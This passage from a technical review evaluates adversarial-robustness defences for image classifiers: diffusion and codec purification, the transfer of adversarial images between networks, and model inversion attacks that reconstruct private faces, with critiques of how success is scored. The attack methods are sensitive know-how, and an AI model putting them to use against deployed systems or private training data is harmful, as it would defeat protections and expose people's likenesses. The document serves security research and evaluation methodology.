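| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

Räber and colleagues argue that realistic reconstructions are inherently more robust, because they stay close to the kind of natural images the classifier was trained on and the invented detail obscures the perturbation. They give three reasons for rejecting gradient masking as the explanation. Accuracy falls close to zero at large perturbation budgets. The loss surface is no rougher at high realism than at low realism. At a budget of 4/255, attacks that use the true gradient work better than attacks that use the gradient of a second network trained to imitate the codec.

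These tests do rule out the crudest form of masking, which affected another codec in the study, Hyperprior. With Hyperprior, accuracy stayed at about 79% under 400 steps of PGD at 8/255, and was almost the same when random numbers replaced the codec's gradient. When the attack used the imitating network's gradient instead, accuracy fell to 0.02%.

The evidence for CRDR is less complete. At both settings, the loss surface is about six times as rough with the codec as without it, so both may mask the gradient to a similar degree. Räber and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that at 16/255 the imitating network sometimes gives the stronger attack. The high-realism setting also starts with 16 points more clean accuracy. Its advantage at 4/255 remains after 400 attack steps, so realism seems to make errors harder to find, but it is still unclear whether it removes them.

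The figures behind Räber and colleagues' claim that CRDR and DiffPure are comparably robust are not good estimates of robustness. CRDR's 35.88% was measured after ten attack steps, and it lost nearly half its accuracy when the attack ran longer. DiffPure's 38.71% comes from Lee and Kim's short ImageNet attack, and it has since done worse under better attacks. In practice, CRDR has the advantage of being much faster. It processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while the improved diffusion purifier that Lee and Kim proposed takes over an hour.

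If purification removed perturbations, it should also help a classifier that is already robust. Nie and colleagues reported that it does help. But when Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, accuracy under attack fell from 69.03% to 58.24%, and a second classifier also lost accuracy. Räber and colleagues added CRDR to 11 leading models from RobustBench and made all of them worse.

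### Where attackers and defenders disagree

Researchers who attack these defences disagree about EOT. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging over all draws misleads the attack, because gradients from runs that no perturbation can break interfere with gradients from vulnerable runs. Their attack therefore concentrates on the vulnerable runs. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds losses at intermediate denoising steps. Kassis and colleagues reply that neither change is necessary once the gradients are correct. With exact gradients and majority voting, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 38.28%, and plain EOT reduced it to 39.45%, a difference of three images. On GDMP, DiffHammer did worse than plain EOT, leaving accuracy at 25.39% rather than 16.8%.

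Kassis and colleagues support their view with a theorem that an attack through the whole defence controls the diffusion model, not just the classifier. The theorem describes the attack as adjusting the model's weights, which is misleading because the weights never change. The argument is sound in that the purifier's output depends on its input, so an attacker with the right gradient can steer that output towards images that the classifier gets wrong. The theorem doesn't show how often this is possible within a given budget. Only experiments can show that, and in them the defence kept some accuracy under majority voting.

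To remove the rest, Kassis and colleagues limited their changes with a measure of perceived similarity instead of the usual budget, ε. They made the changes smooth and spread them over neighbouring pixels, so that random noise was less likely to drown them out. This reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10, by majority vote over 128 runs, and to zero on ImageNet. The attack shows that DiffPure doesn't stop subtle changes in general, but it doesn't test the accuracy claimed at 8/255, because the perturbations may exceed that limit.

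Defenders have since started to test against this attack. *TARO* (2026) confirms that it reduces the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, and reports that a new purifier, which optimises the image during cleaning, is substantially more robust. The new purifier also withstood images made to attack one of the standard purifiers, but this is an easier test because those images were not designed to defeat the new one. Surviving an attack that someone else designed specifically for TARO would be more convincing evidence.

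Kassis and colleagues suggest that future purifiers might hide part of their random process from the attacker. A white-box attacker is allowed to know how the defence draws its noise, but not the noise drawn in a given run. Hiding the procedure as well would change the threat model, and a high robustness score might then mean only that the attacker lacked the right gradient.

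## Adversarial images carried from one network to another

Part of the evidence for the TARO purifier came from images made to attack a different purifier. In a transfer test like this, an attacker uses the weights of a source network to make an adversarial image, then runs the finished image through a target network. This is the most direct way to check whether a white-box success carries over, but the result depends on the choice of networks, the attack budget and which images are counted.

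### Which images count

Let $x_i^A$ be the perturbed version of image $x_i$ made on network A. The transfer rate to network B is

$$T(A \to B) = \frac{\#\{i : B(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ B(x_i^A) \neq y_i\}}{\#\{i : B(x_i) = y_i\}}.$$

Both counts leave out images that B misclassified before the attack. Suppose B misclassifies 200 of 1,000 clean images, and after the attack misclassifies those 200 and 80 more. Its error rate is then 28%, but the transfer rate is 10%, because the attack caused errors on only 80 of the 800 images B had classified correctly.

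*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared over a hundred attacks by the share of all perturbed images that a network misclassified. Adding random resizing and momentum to a plain iterative attack raised the average share on seven ordinary networks from about 20% to 51%. On an adversarially trained network, it rose only from 39.7% to 41.4%, and that network would probably have misclassified most of the images it got wrong without any attack.

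*The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) lists three possible denominators for the transfer rate: all images, those the target classifies correctly, and those both networks classify correctly. The resulting rates can differ by several percentage points. If the source is robust, one should also check how many of the adversarial images it misclassifies are also misclassified by the target, because the attack may have failed against the source on most images.

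### Overfitting to the source network

A white-box attack raises the source network's loss, which doesn't depend on any other network. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argue that networks learn similar class boundaries, but that each also has its own small regions near an image where it makes errors. An attack that takes many small steps can end in such a region, and the resulting image fools only the source.

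They compared FGSM with its iterative version, which is PGD without the random start, at a budget of 16 brightness levels. On Inception-v3, the network used to craft the images, the iterative attack succeeded on 100% of images and FGSM on 72.3%. On a related network, Inception-v4, FGSM did better, succeeding on 28.2% of images compared with 22.8% for the iterative attack. As the number of steps rose from one to ten, the iterative attack transferred less and less well.

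Their remedy, momentum, makes each step follow a running sum of gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values gives every step the same weight. With the momentum decay factor μ set to 1, directions that keep reversing cancel out and persistent ones build up. Adding momentum raised the attack's success rate on Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, while its success rate on the source network stayed at 100%.

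Overfitting may not explain the whole improvement. Momentum makes reversals rarer, so the perturbation is also larger on average, which may help it transfer. Dong and colleagues mention this possibility.

They also compare making an adversarial image to training a model, with the attacked networks as the training data. On this view, attacking more networks at once should help the image generalise, and it did. Images made on three networks together fooled Inception-v3, which was not one of the three, 87.9% of the time, compared with 69.8% for images made on the best single network.

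In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) borrowed data augmentation, another method from training. Before computing each gradient, their attack has a one-half probability of randomly resizing the image and padding it with zeros. This makes the attack less likely to produce a perturbation that works only at one exact size and position. They attacked Inception-v3, changing each pixel value by at most 15 levels, on 5,000 images that every tested network classified correctly.

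| Attack | Success on Inception-v3 (source) | Success on Inception-v4 (target) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.9% | 14.8% |
| With random resizing | 99.9% | 35.5% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% |
| With both | 99.9% | 63.9% |

All four iterative attacks look equally good on the source, so white-box success says almost nothing about how well they transfer.

### Transfer rates in 2026

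*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares newer attacks on 500 ImageNet-style images that all the networks classified correctly. The adversarial images are made on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested on three ordinary networks of other designs. OPS, which transferred best, accumulates gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image.

| Attack and budget | ResNet-50 (source) | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
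|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 16/255 | 100.0% | 8.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| OPS, 16/255 | 99.8% | 83.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 100.0% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| OPS, 4/255 | 96.4% | 21.8% | 8.2% | 13.0% |

Wang, Ge and colleagues report a higher figure for OPS: images also made on a ResNet-50 fooled their Swin network 96.3% of the time at 16/255. They included images that the network misclassified without any attack, but these can hardly account for the 29-point difference, since plain iterative FGSM fooled the same network on only 15.7% of images. The two studies may have used different versions of Swin or different attack settings.

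The choice of source network affects transfer as much as the choice of attack. At 16/255, PGD's average transfer rate to ordinary networks rose from 6.2% to 78.5% when the source was an adversarially trained Swin-B instead of the ordinary ResNet-50. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* suggests that such a large perturbation may damage the image enough to make any network misclassify it, and that 4/255 is therefore better for measuring transfer.

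A technique that improves transfer from one source network can reduce it from another. Jiang and Chen attacked four ImageNet networks with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Adding random resizing to a momentum attack raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% when the source was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the source was adversarially trained. They suggest as a possible explanation that resizing shifts the gradient away from its true direction on both kinds of network but also averages out noise, and that an adversarially trained network's gradient has little noise to remove. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10 and almost absent on CIFAR-100.

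### Four adversarially trained networks

Wang and colleagues, who devised the DUCAT defence, used transfer to argue that some images are hard for every adversarially trained network. They had first attacked four differently trained ResNet-18s separately with PGD-10. On more than 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images, either all four networks withstood the attack or all four failed. If each network had withstood a random half of the images, this would have happened on only 12.5% of them.

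They then made adversarial images on one network, separated those that fooled it from those that did not, and tested both groups on the other three. Images that had fooled the source network usually fooled the others too, while the rest usually failed again. The results were similar whichever network was the source. Wang and colleagues concluded that the vulnerability is a property of the images rather than of any particular model or training method.

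Some of this agreement probably has nothing to do with the attack. At least three of the four networks misclassify 17% to 22% of clean test images, and Wang and colleagues seem to have counted these errors as successful attacks. An image that all four networks misclassify without any attack would appear to transfer perfectly.

The networks also share an architecture, a training set and the general method of adversarial training, so they may have learned the same weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* partly tests this on four adversarially trained ImageNet networks of different designs. At 4/255, PGD fooled the ResNet-50 on 32.2% of the images, and the same perturbed images fooled the ViT-B on 8.4% and the ConvNeXt-B on 1.4%. So at most 26% of the images that fooled the ResNet-50 also fooled the ViT-B, and at most 4% also fooled the ConvNeXt-B. Across all twelve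 pairs of source and target, this upper limit ranged from 4% to 52%.

Adversarial images therefore seem to transfer much less between different designs once clean errors are excluded, though the data set and budget also differ from those in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Their view that some images are hard for every such network could still be right, because an image may lie close to a class boundary in all four networks and need a different perturbation for each. A more direct test would be to attack each of the four designs separately and count how often the attacks succeed on the same images.

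Adversarial images do not always transfer between networks that share an architecture. At 4/255, PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and images made on the adversarially trained one fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that adversarially trained networks resist images made on ordinary networks but are much more vulnerable to images made on one another.

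Shared data may matter more. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that networks rely on patterns that predict the class well but can be altered by a small perturbation. Because these patterns are in the data, separately trained networks learn many of the same ones. In one test, networks of five architectures trained on a ResNet-50's adversarial images, with each image labelled as the wrong class the attack had aimed for. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial images fooled normally trained networks of that architecture.

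Sharing part of the defended system can also greatly increase transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that images made through one fast diffusion purifier, at 4/255, succeeded against other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average. All the purifiers fed the same undefended ResNet-50. The shared classifier does not fully explain the result, because images made through weaker purifiers transferred poorly to the diffusion purifiers.

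### Copies that differ only in their random seed

To isolate what an attack has fitted to one set of weights, an evaluator can train the same defence twice from different random starting weights, then test one network on adversarial images made against the other. Mądry and colleagues used this design, with seven steps of PGD at 8/255. Other work shows how much the starting weights alone can matter.

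*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) describes an experiment with 102 classifiers that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their starting weights. Two served as sources for matching sets of 10,000 adversarial images. In about 80% of cases, the choice of source made no difference to how an image transferred, but much of this agreement apparently came from images that did not transfer at all. On a "non-zero" measure, agreement was 14% for targeted attacks and 27% for untargeted ones. The result suggests that a single source network is a poor guide to which images will transfer, although these classifiers were not copies of a defence.

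*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports that attacks also tend to transfer better between adversarially trained networks that began from the same weights. In one pair of CIFAR-10 networks with the same starting weights but different adversarial training, iterative FGSM images with a budget of 16 levels reduced accuracy to zero on the network used to make them. They reduced the other network's accuracy to 13.4% in one direction and 18.2% in the other.

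A retrained copy may also have a different level of robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured robustness by formal proof rather than by attack, and found a gap of 83% between the best and worst of ten seeds. An image may therefore fail on a retrained copy because the copy is more robust, not because the attack was overfitted. Running the white-box attack on both models would distinguish these explanations.

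### Two mistaken conclusions

The errors an attack causes in one network are real even if its adversarial images rarely fool other networks. PGD at 4/255 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on all 500 images, but the resulting adversarial images fooled the three other ordinary networks only 2.8% of the time on average. This low transfer rate is not evidence that the other three are robust, because an attacker with their weights would run PGD on them directly.

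Conversely, an attack that transfers well is not necessarily close to the best possible attack on its source. In Dong and colleagues' tests, FGSM transferred better than its iterative version but missed more than a quarter of the errors on the source. Among the four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, PGD and OPS transferred almost equally well, with average rates of 5.8% and 5.9%. But on the ResNet-50 used as the source, PGD found errors on 32.2% of the images and OPS on only 13.4%. An evaluator who chose OPS because it transferred well would have put that network's accuracy under attack at 86.6%, although PGD showed it was at most 67.8%.

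### When a transferred attack beats the white-box attack

A white-box attack could, in principle, find any adversarial image that another network produced within the same budget. If transferred images lower accuracy more than the white-box attack does, the white-box attack has missed errors. For example, if a network has 70% accuracy under a white-box attack and 55% on transferred images, its robust accuracy is at most 55%, and the white-box attack missed errors on at least 15% of the images.

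When transferred images fool a network more often than a white-box attack does, gradient masking is usually suspected. A transferred image is made with the source network's gradient, so it can succeed even if the target's own gradient is zero or points the wrong way. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that a network trained on its own single-step adversarial images had an error rate of 2.2% under white-box FGSM and up to 10.8% under transferred attacks. When training also included images made on other networks, the rates were 7.0% and 6.6%, so this sign of masking disappeared. The comparison is somewhat unequal because FGSM is single-step and the transferred attacks included iterative ones.

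*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) reports the same sign in a small, undefended CIFAR-10 network. Many of the images on which the white-box attack failed had a cross-entropy loss below 10<sup>−8</sup>, because the gap between the logits was so large. Aiming the attack at the second most likely class instead, which restores the gradient, raised its success rate by up to 11 points for FGSM and 4.5 points for PGD at 8/255.

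A transferred attack that succeeds more often than a white-box attack is a reason to look for masking but does not prove it, because the white-box attack may have had too few steps or a smaller budget. Comparing the attacks image by image is more sensitive, because a transferred attack with a lower overall success rate may still break some images that the white-box attack missed.

The same test would be easy to run on a super-fitted network. An evaluator could make adversarial images on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with the margin loss, as Carlini and Wagner did for defensive distillation, and count the new errors the super-fitted network makes on them. This doesn't require the super-fitted network's gradient.

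If no new errors appear, the source may have been a bad choice. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 failed on only 0.4% of the images from an ordinary ResNet-50, but on 32.2% under its own white-box PGD. Another adversarially trained network would usually be a better source for such a target. Jiang and Chen's results suggest leaving out the random resizing, because it would weaken the attack and make the target look more robust than it is.

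## Model inversion: attacks whose score can exceed what they recovered

Anyone can check whether an adversarial image works by running it through the attacked network and seeing whether the label is wrong. In a model inversion attack, the attacker has the weights of a model trained on private data, such as a face classifier, and tries to find out what the people in the training photographs look like. The attack succeeds if it produces a recognisable likeness, but the attacker can't confirm this from the model's output.

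An inversion attack can fail because it searches badly, which makes a leaky model look private. It can also produce a face that the model, and even an independent classifier, identifies as the right person even though it looks nothing like them.

### Turning a class into a face

The attacker picks a person $y$ and looks for an image that the model assigns to $y$ with high probability. A great many images meet this condition, so current attacks search only among realistic faces. They use a generator $G$, a network that has learned from public photographs of other people to turn a list of numbers $z$ into a face. With both networks fixed, the attack adjusts $z$ to find

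$$z^* = \arg\min_z \big[-\log p_y(G(z)) + \lambda\, L_{\text{prior}}(z)\big].$$

The first term, called the identity loss, is the cross-entropy (CE) loss for the chosen person. The second term keeps the result looking like a natural face. The attack has no perturbation budget, because the attacker isn't trying to hide a change to an existing image.

At best, model inversion attacks produce a typical portrait. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* points out that recent attacks recover a person's general appearance across all the photographs with their label, rather than one particular photograph.

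The usual score, called attack accuracy, is the share of attacks for which a second classifier's top guess is the intended person. This classifier is trained on the same private photographs as the target model, but with a different design or different starting weights. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as a proxy for human inspection. The Inception-v3 networks used for scoring in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) correctly classify 96.53% of test images from FaceScrub and 94.87% from CelebA, two collections of celebrity photographs. But accuracy on real photographs is only weak evidence of accuracy on images that an attack has optimised to score well on a similar classifier.

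### Reconstructions that fit one model too closely

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "MI overfitting" for reconstructions that fit accidental features of the target model's weights and miss what makes the person recognisable. They took 1,500 reconstructions that an earlier attack, KEDMI, had made from the face classifier IR152, and ran them through another face classifier, VGG16. For 26.7%, the identity loss was low on IR152 but high on VGG16. These images were fitted to the attacked model, much like adversarial images that fail to transfer.

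Nguyen and colleagues' remedy resembles attacking several networks at once. The attacker has no private photographs to train more classifiers on, so they train three smaller networks to imitate the target network's outputs on public photographs. The attack then minimises the average identity loss over all four networks. Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the CE loss with one that directly raises the target person's logit, because the CE loss can fall when other people's logits drop, even if the image gets no closer to the target person.

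Together, the two changes raised KEDMI's attack accuracy on IR152 from 80.53% to 92.93%. The imitating networks alone raised it to 84.73% and the new loss function alone to 92.47%, so most of the improvement came from the loss function.

The combined attack, LOMMA, also did well against BiDO, a defence that tries to limit how much information about the input reaches the model's inner layers. On a defended network, KEDMI's attack accuracy was 42.80% and LOMMA's was 70.47%, close to the 74.00% that KEDMI, the older attack, achieved without the defence. BiDO still lowered LOMMA's accuracy by about 20 points, from 90.27% on the undefended network, compared with about 31 points for KEDMI. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless call BiDO "rather ineffective" against their attack.

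All these figures come from a second classifier trained on the private photographs. If four networks classify an image as the target person, a fifth is more likely to do so too, whether or not the image looks like that person. The higher scores could therefore reflect better likenesses or only better transfer between networks.

### A judge from outside the task

In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) replaced the second classifier with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text. They gave it each reconstruction alongside four real photographs of the target person and asked whether the images showed the same person. Gemini's training differs greatly from a face classifier's, so images optimised against such a classifier should be less likely to mislead Gemini. On real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini answered yes for 93.84% of matching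 pairs and 4.41% of mismatched ones.

They tested 27 combinations of attack, target model and data. One was the Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA), a standard attack for high-resolution images, against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub. Of every 1,000 reconstructions, Gemini accepted 284 as likenesses and rejected 716. The second classifier passed 268 of the accepted reconstructions and 645 of the rejected ones, so about 71% of the reported successes (645 of 913) were false by Gemini's labels.

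Ho and colleagues instead emphasise the share of Gemini's rejections that the second classifier passes, which reaches 99%. Calculated from their tables, the share of reported successes that are false ranges from 19% to 98%. The table below gives this second share and both judges' scores for some of the combinations. PLG-MI and IF-GMI are two further attacks.

| Attack and private data | Source of the generator's images | Second classifier | Gemini | Reported successes that Gemini rejects |
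|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub | Photographs from Flickr | 91.39% | 28.37% | 71% |
| IF-GMI, FaceScrub | Photographs from Flickr | 95.85% | 34.46% | 65% |
| IF-GMI, FaceScrub | Artworks | 72.50% | 1.56% | 98% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% | 26% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | Photographs from Flickr | 88.67% | 48.47% | 51% |
| LOMMA on IR152, CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 90.40% | 79.80% | 19% |

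The share of false successes depends heavily on the generator's training images. In the attacks on CelebA models, 19% to 33% of reported successes were false when the generator was trained on other people in CelebA, and 44% to 61% when it was trained on Flickr photographs. The second case is more likely for a real attacker.

These results also help to show what LOMMA gained over KEDMI. On IR152 with the CelebA generator, LOMMA led by 11 points according to the second classifier and 13 according to Gemini, so the improvement was real. With the Flickr generator, it led by 26 points according to the second classifier but only 7 according to Gemini, so most of that gain was probably better transfer to the second classifier.

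### Why the second classifier accepts them

Ho and colleagues attribute many of the false successes to Type I adversarial examples, which, unlike ordinary ones, change what a person sees but not the model's answer. They call the two mathematically equivalent, but this follows from the definitions, since both are images that the model accepts and a person would reject, and it doesn't explain why the model accepts them.

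Their control experiment is more informative. The Inception-v3 judge passed 89.04% of the PPA reconstructions that had failed the likeness test. It passed only 0.94% of random real faces that Ho and colleagues had labelled with the names of random people in FaceScrub. The optimisation must therefore have put something into the failed reconstructions that makes the judge classify them as the target. But this might be a partial likeness, such as the right hair and face shape, rather than a pattern that people can't see. Real photographs of lookalikes would have been a fairer comparison than random faces.

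Ho and colleagues also checked Gemini against people. Four raters judged 300 reconstructions, and the 215 on which at least three agreed became the reference. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the images that people accepted. Its acceptance rate for images that people rejected is 22.88% in one table and 15.13% in another. The second classifier passed 43.70% of the images that people rejected. That error rate is high, but when Gemini's verdicts were the reference, the rate was above 60% in 20 of the 27 combinations. The human sample was small and left out the doubtful cases, so it is better evidence for the direction of the finding than for its magnitude.

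Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, and evaluation methods still differ between papers. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* still used Inception-v3 for evaluation, while *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) had people evaluate its reconstructions on three data sets.

### Defences that looked private under a fixed attack

An evaluation can exaggerate a leak by counting false likenesses as successes, but it can also miss a leak if the attack is badly chosen. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, argue that evaluations of many defences have missed leaks in this way, because evaluators usually run PPA with its published loss and settings even when the defence disrupts the gradients PPA needs.

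The NegLS defence makes the target model overconfident through negative label smoothing. Its training labels give the right class slightly more than 100% and the others slightly less than zero. PPA's attack accuracy was 10.5% against a NegLS model trained on FaceScrub, compared with 82.3% against an undefended one.

Smith and colleagues kept the target models and the generator and made two changes to PPA. They raised its learning rate tenfold, and they replaced its loss with either plain CE or CE with negative label smoothing. For $C$ people and smoothing $\alpha=-0.05$, the second version gives the chosen person $c$ the label

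$$q_c = 1-\alpha+\frac{\alpha}{C}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - q_c,$$

where $z_c$ is now that person's logit. FaceScrub has 530 people, which makes $q_c$ about 1.05. As $p_c$ approaches 1, the derivative of plain CE vanishes, but the smoothed version's approaches −0.05. The attack therefore keeps raising the logit after the model is already certain.

The table shows results for ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub. "Adapted" means the best result among standard PPA and the two new versions. The last two columns give the distance between the reconstructions and real photographs of the target, measured by a separate face-recognition network, FaceNet. A smaller distance means a closer match.

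| Target model | Attack accuracy, fixed | Attack accuracy, adapted | Distance, fixed | Distance, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% | 0.806 | 0.712 |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 1.217 | 0.796 |
| TL-DMI (trains only the later layers on private photographs) | 15.1% | 45.9% | 1.088 | 0.954 |
| Trap-MID (plants trigger patterns to divert the attack) | 40.1% | 87.3% | 0.980 | 0.777 |
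| MixUp (ordinary training on blended images) | 48.8% | 90.6% | 0.932 | 0.725 |

The undefended model also leaked more under the adapted attacks, so the fair measure of a defence is its advantage over that model. This advantage fell from 72 points to 28 for NegLS and from 42 to 10 for Trap-MID. The designers of NegLS had tested a higher learning rate and the CE loss only separately.

The results on CelebA are less damaging to NegLS. Adaptation raised attack accuracy on the undefended model from 45.9% to 69.5%, but on NegLS only from 34.0% to 35.9%, so the defence's advantage grew. When Smith and colleagues applied the new settings to another attack, IF-GMI, the settings helped against only three of 13 models. One of the three was NegLS, where attack accuracy rose from 8.7% to 53.2%.

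Reporting the best of several attacks is safe for adversarial images, because each misclassification is a real failure of the model. In model inversion, the highest score may go to the attack whose images best suit the classifier that scores them, rather than the attack that recovers the closest likenesses. This is unlikely for the models in the table, because their FaceNet distances all fell. On a model with mild adversarial training, however, one of the new attacks raised accuracy from 67.6% to 84.2% while the distance rose slightly, from 0.758 to 0.766, so the higher accuracy may not reflect better likenesses.

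### The same faces under two judges

Smith and colleagues also scored saved reconstructions with two evaluators, the usual Inception-v3 and an adversarially trained copy that they call the robust evaluator. The table shows the results for standard PPA on FaceScrub.

| Target model | Standard judge | Robust judge | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 23.2% | 0.980 |
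| NegLS | 10.5% | 6.9% | 1.217 |
| Mild adversarial training | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Strong adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |

According to the standard judge, the undefended model leaks almost twice as much as the one with strong adversarial training. The robust judge reverses the ranking. The judges are 96.9% and 93.3% accurate on real FaceScrub photographs, so neither is simply a poor classifier.

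Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) propose an explanation in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*. They argue that some defences protect privacy by making the model rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to a person. To test this, they trained a model to rely on such patterns, and attack accuracy fell from 84% to 6.5%. Smith and colleagues' adapted attacks barely raised the leakage of models trained this way.

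A judge also has a feature basis, the set of patterns it uses to recognise a class. A standard judge may accept a reconstruction because of patterns no person would notice, or fail to detect visible facial structure recovered from an adversarially trained model. Smith and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to use judges with different feature bases. They treat no judge as ground truth, and use the disagreement between judges to measure how much the result depends on the choice of judge.

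The robust judge's 90.1% may be too high for the same reason that Ho and colleagues distrust the standard score. That judge and the strongly adversarially trained target were trained on the same faces with the same perturbation budget, so misleading features could transfer easily between them. Measured by FaceNet, that target's reconstructions are slightly farther from the real photographs than the undefended model's are, which doesn't support a leak twice as large.

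The case against fixed attacks holds under both judges. Measured by the robust judge, adapting the attack raised its accuracy from 6.9% to 47.6% on NegLS and from 23.2% to 65.5% on Trap-MID.

Smith and colleagues also propose that robustness to adversarial examples predicts leakage in general. They fitted a regression to undefended models and three defences, then tested it on other defences and training methods. Adapting the attack and using the robust judge raised the pseudo-R², a measure of fit, from 0.598 to 0.740 on those held-out models. The relationship is far from exact. Trap-MID's accuracy on FaceScrub fell to zero under AutoAttack at a budget of only 0.0005, yet the adapted attack scored 87.3% on it.

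### Both errors in one defence

TL-DMI, the defence that trains only the later layers on private photographs, has been re-examined in both ways. Ho and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-101 against standard PPA, alongside RoLSS, which removes some of the network's skip connections.

| ResNet-101 on FaceScrub | Second classifier | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.69% | 28.68% |
| TL-DMI | 34.17% | 25.09% |
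| RoLSS | 43.47% | 19.46% |

The second classifier's scores greatly overstated the attack's success on the undefended model. They also overstated the benefit of TL-DMI, which appeared to prevent 50 points of leakage but prevented fewer than four when Gemini did the scoring. The two defences ranked in the opposite order under the two measures. Ho and colleagues suggest that reconstructions from a TL-DMI model transfer less well to the second classifier because its early layers were trained on the private photographs and the TL-DMI model's were not. If so, the defence would lower the score mainly by removing false successes.

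Smith and colleagues found that standard PPA had also missed much of what an attacker could extract from TL-DMI. Their adapted attack tripled the measured leakage from a ResNet-152 trained with this defence. They did not show those reconstructions to people or to Gemini, and Ho and colleagues did not adapt the attack, so neither study establishes how many recognisable faces a well-tuned attack can recover from a model defended with TL-DMI.
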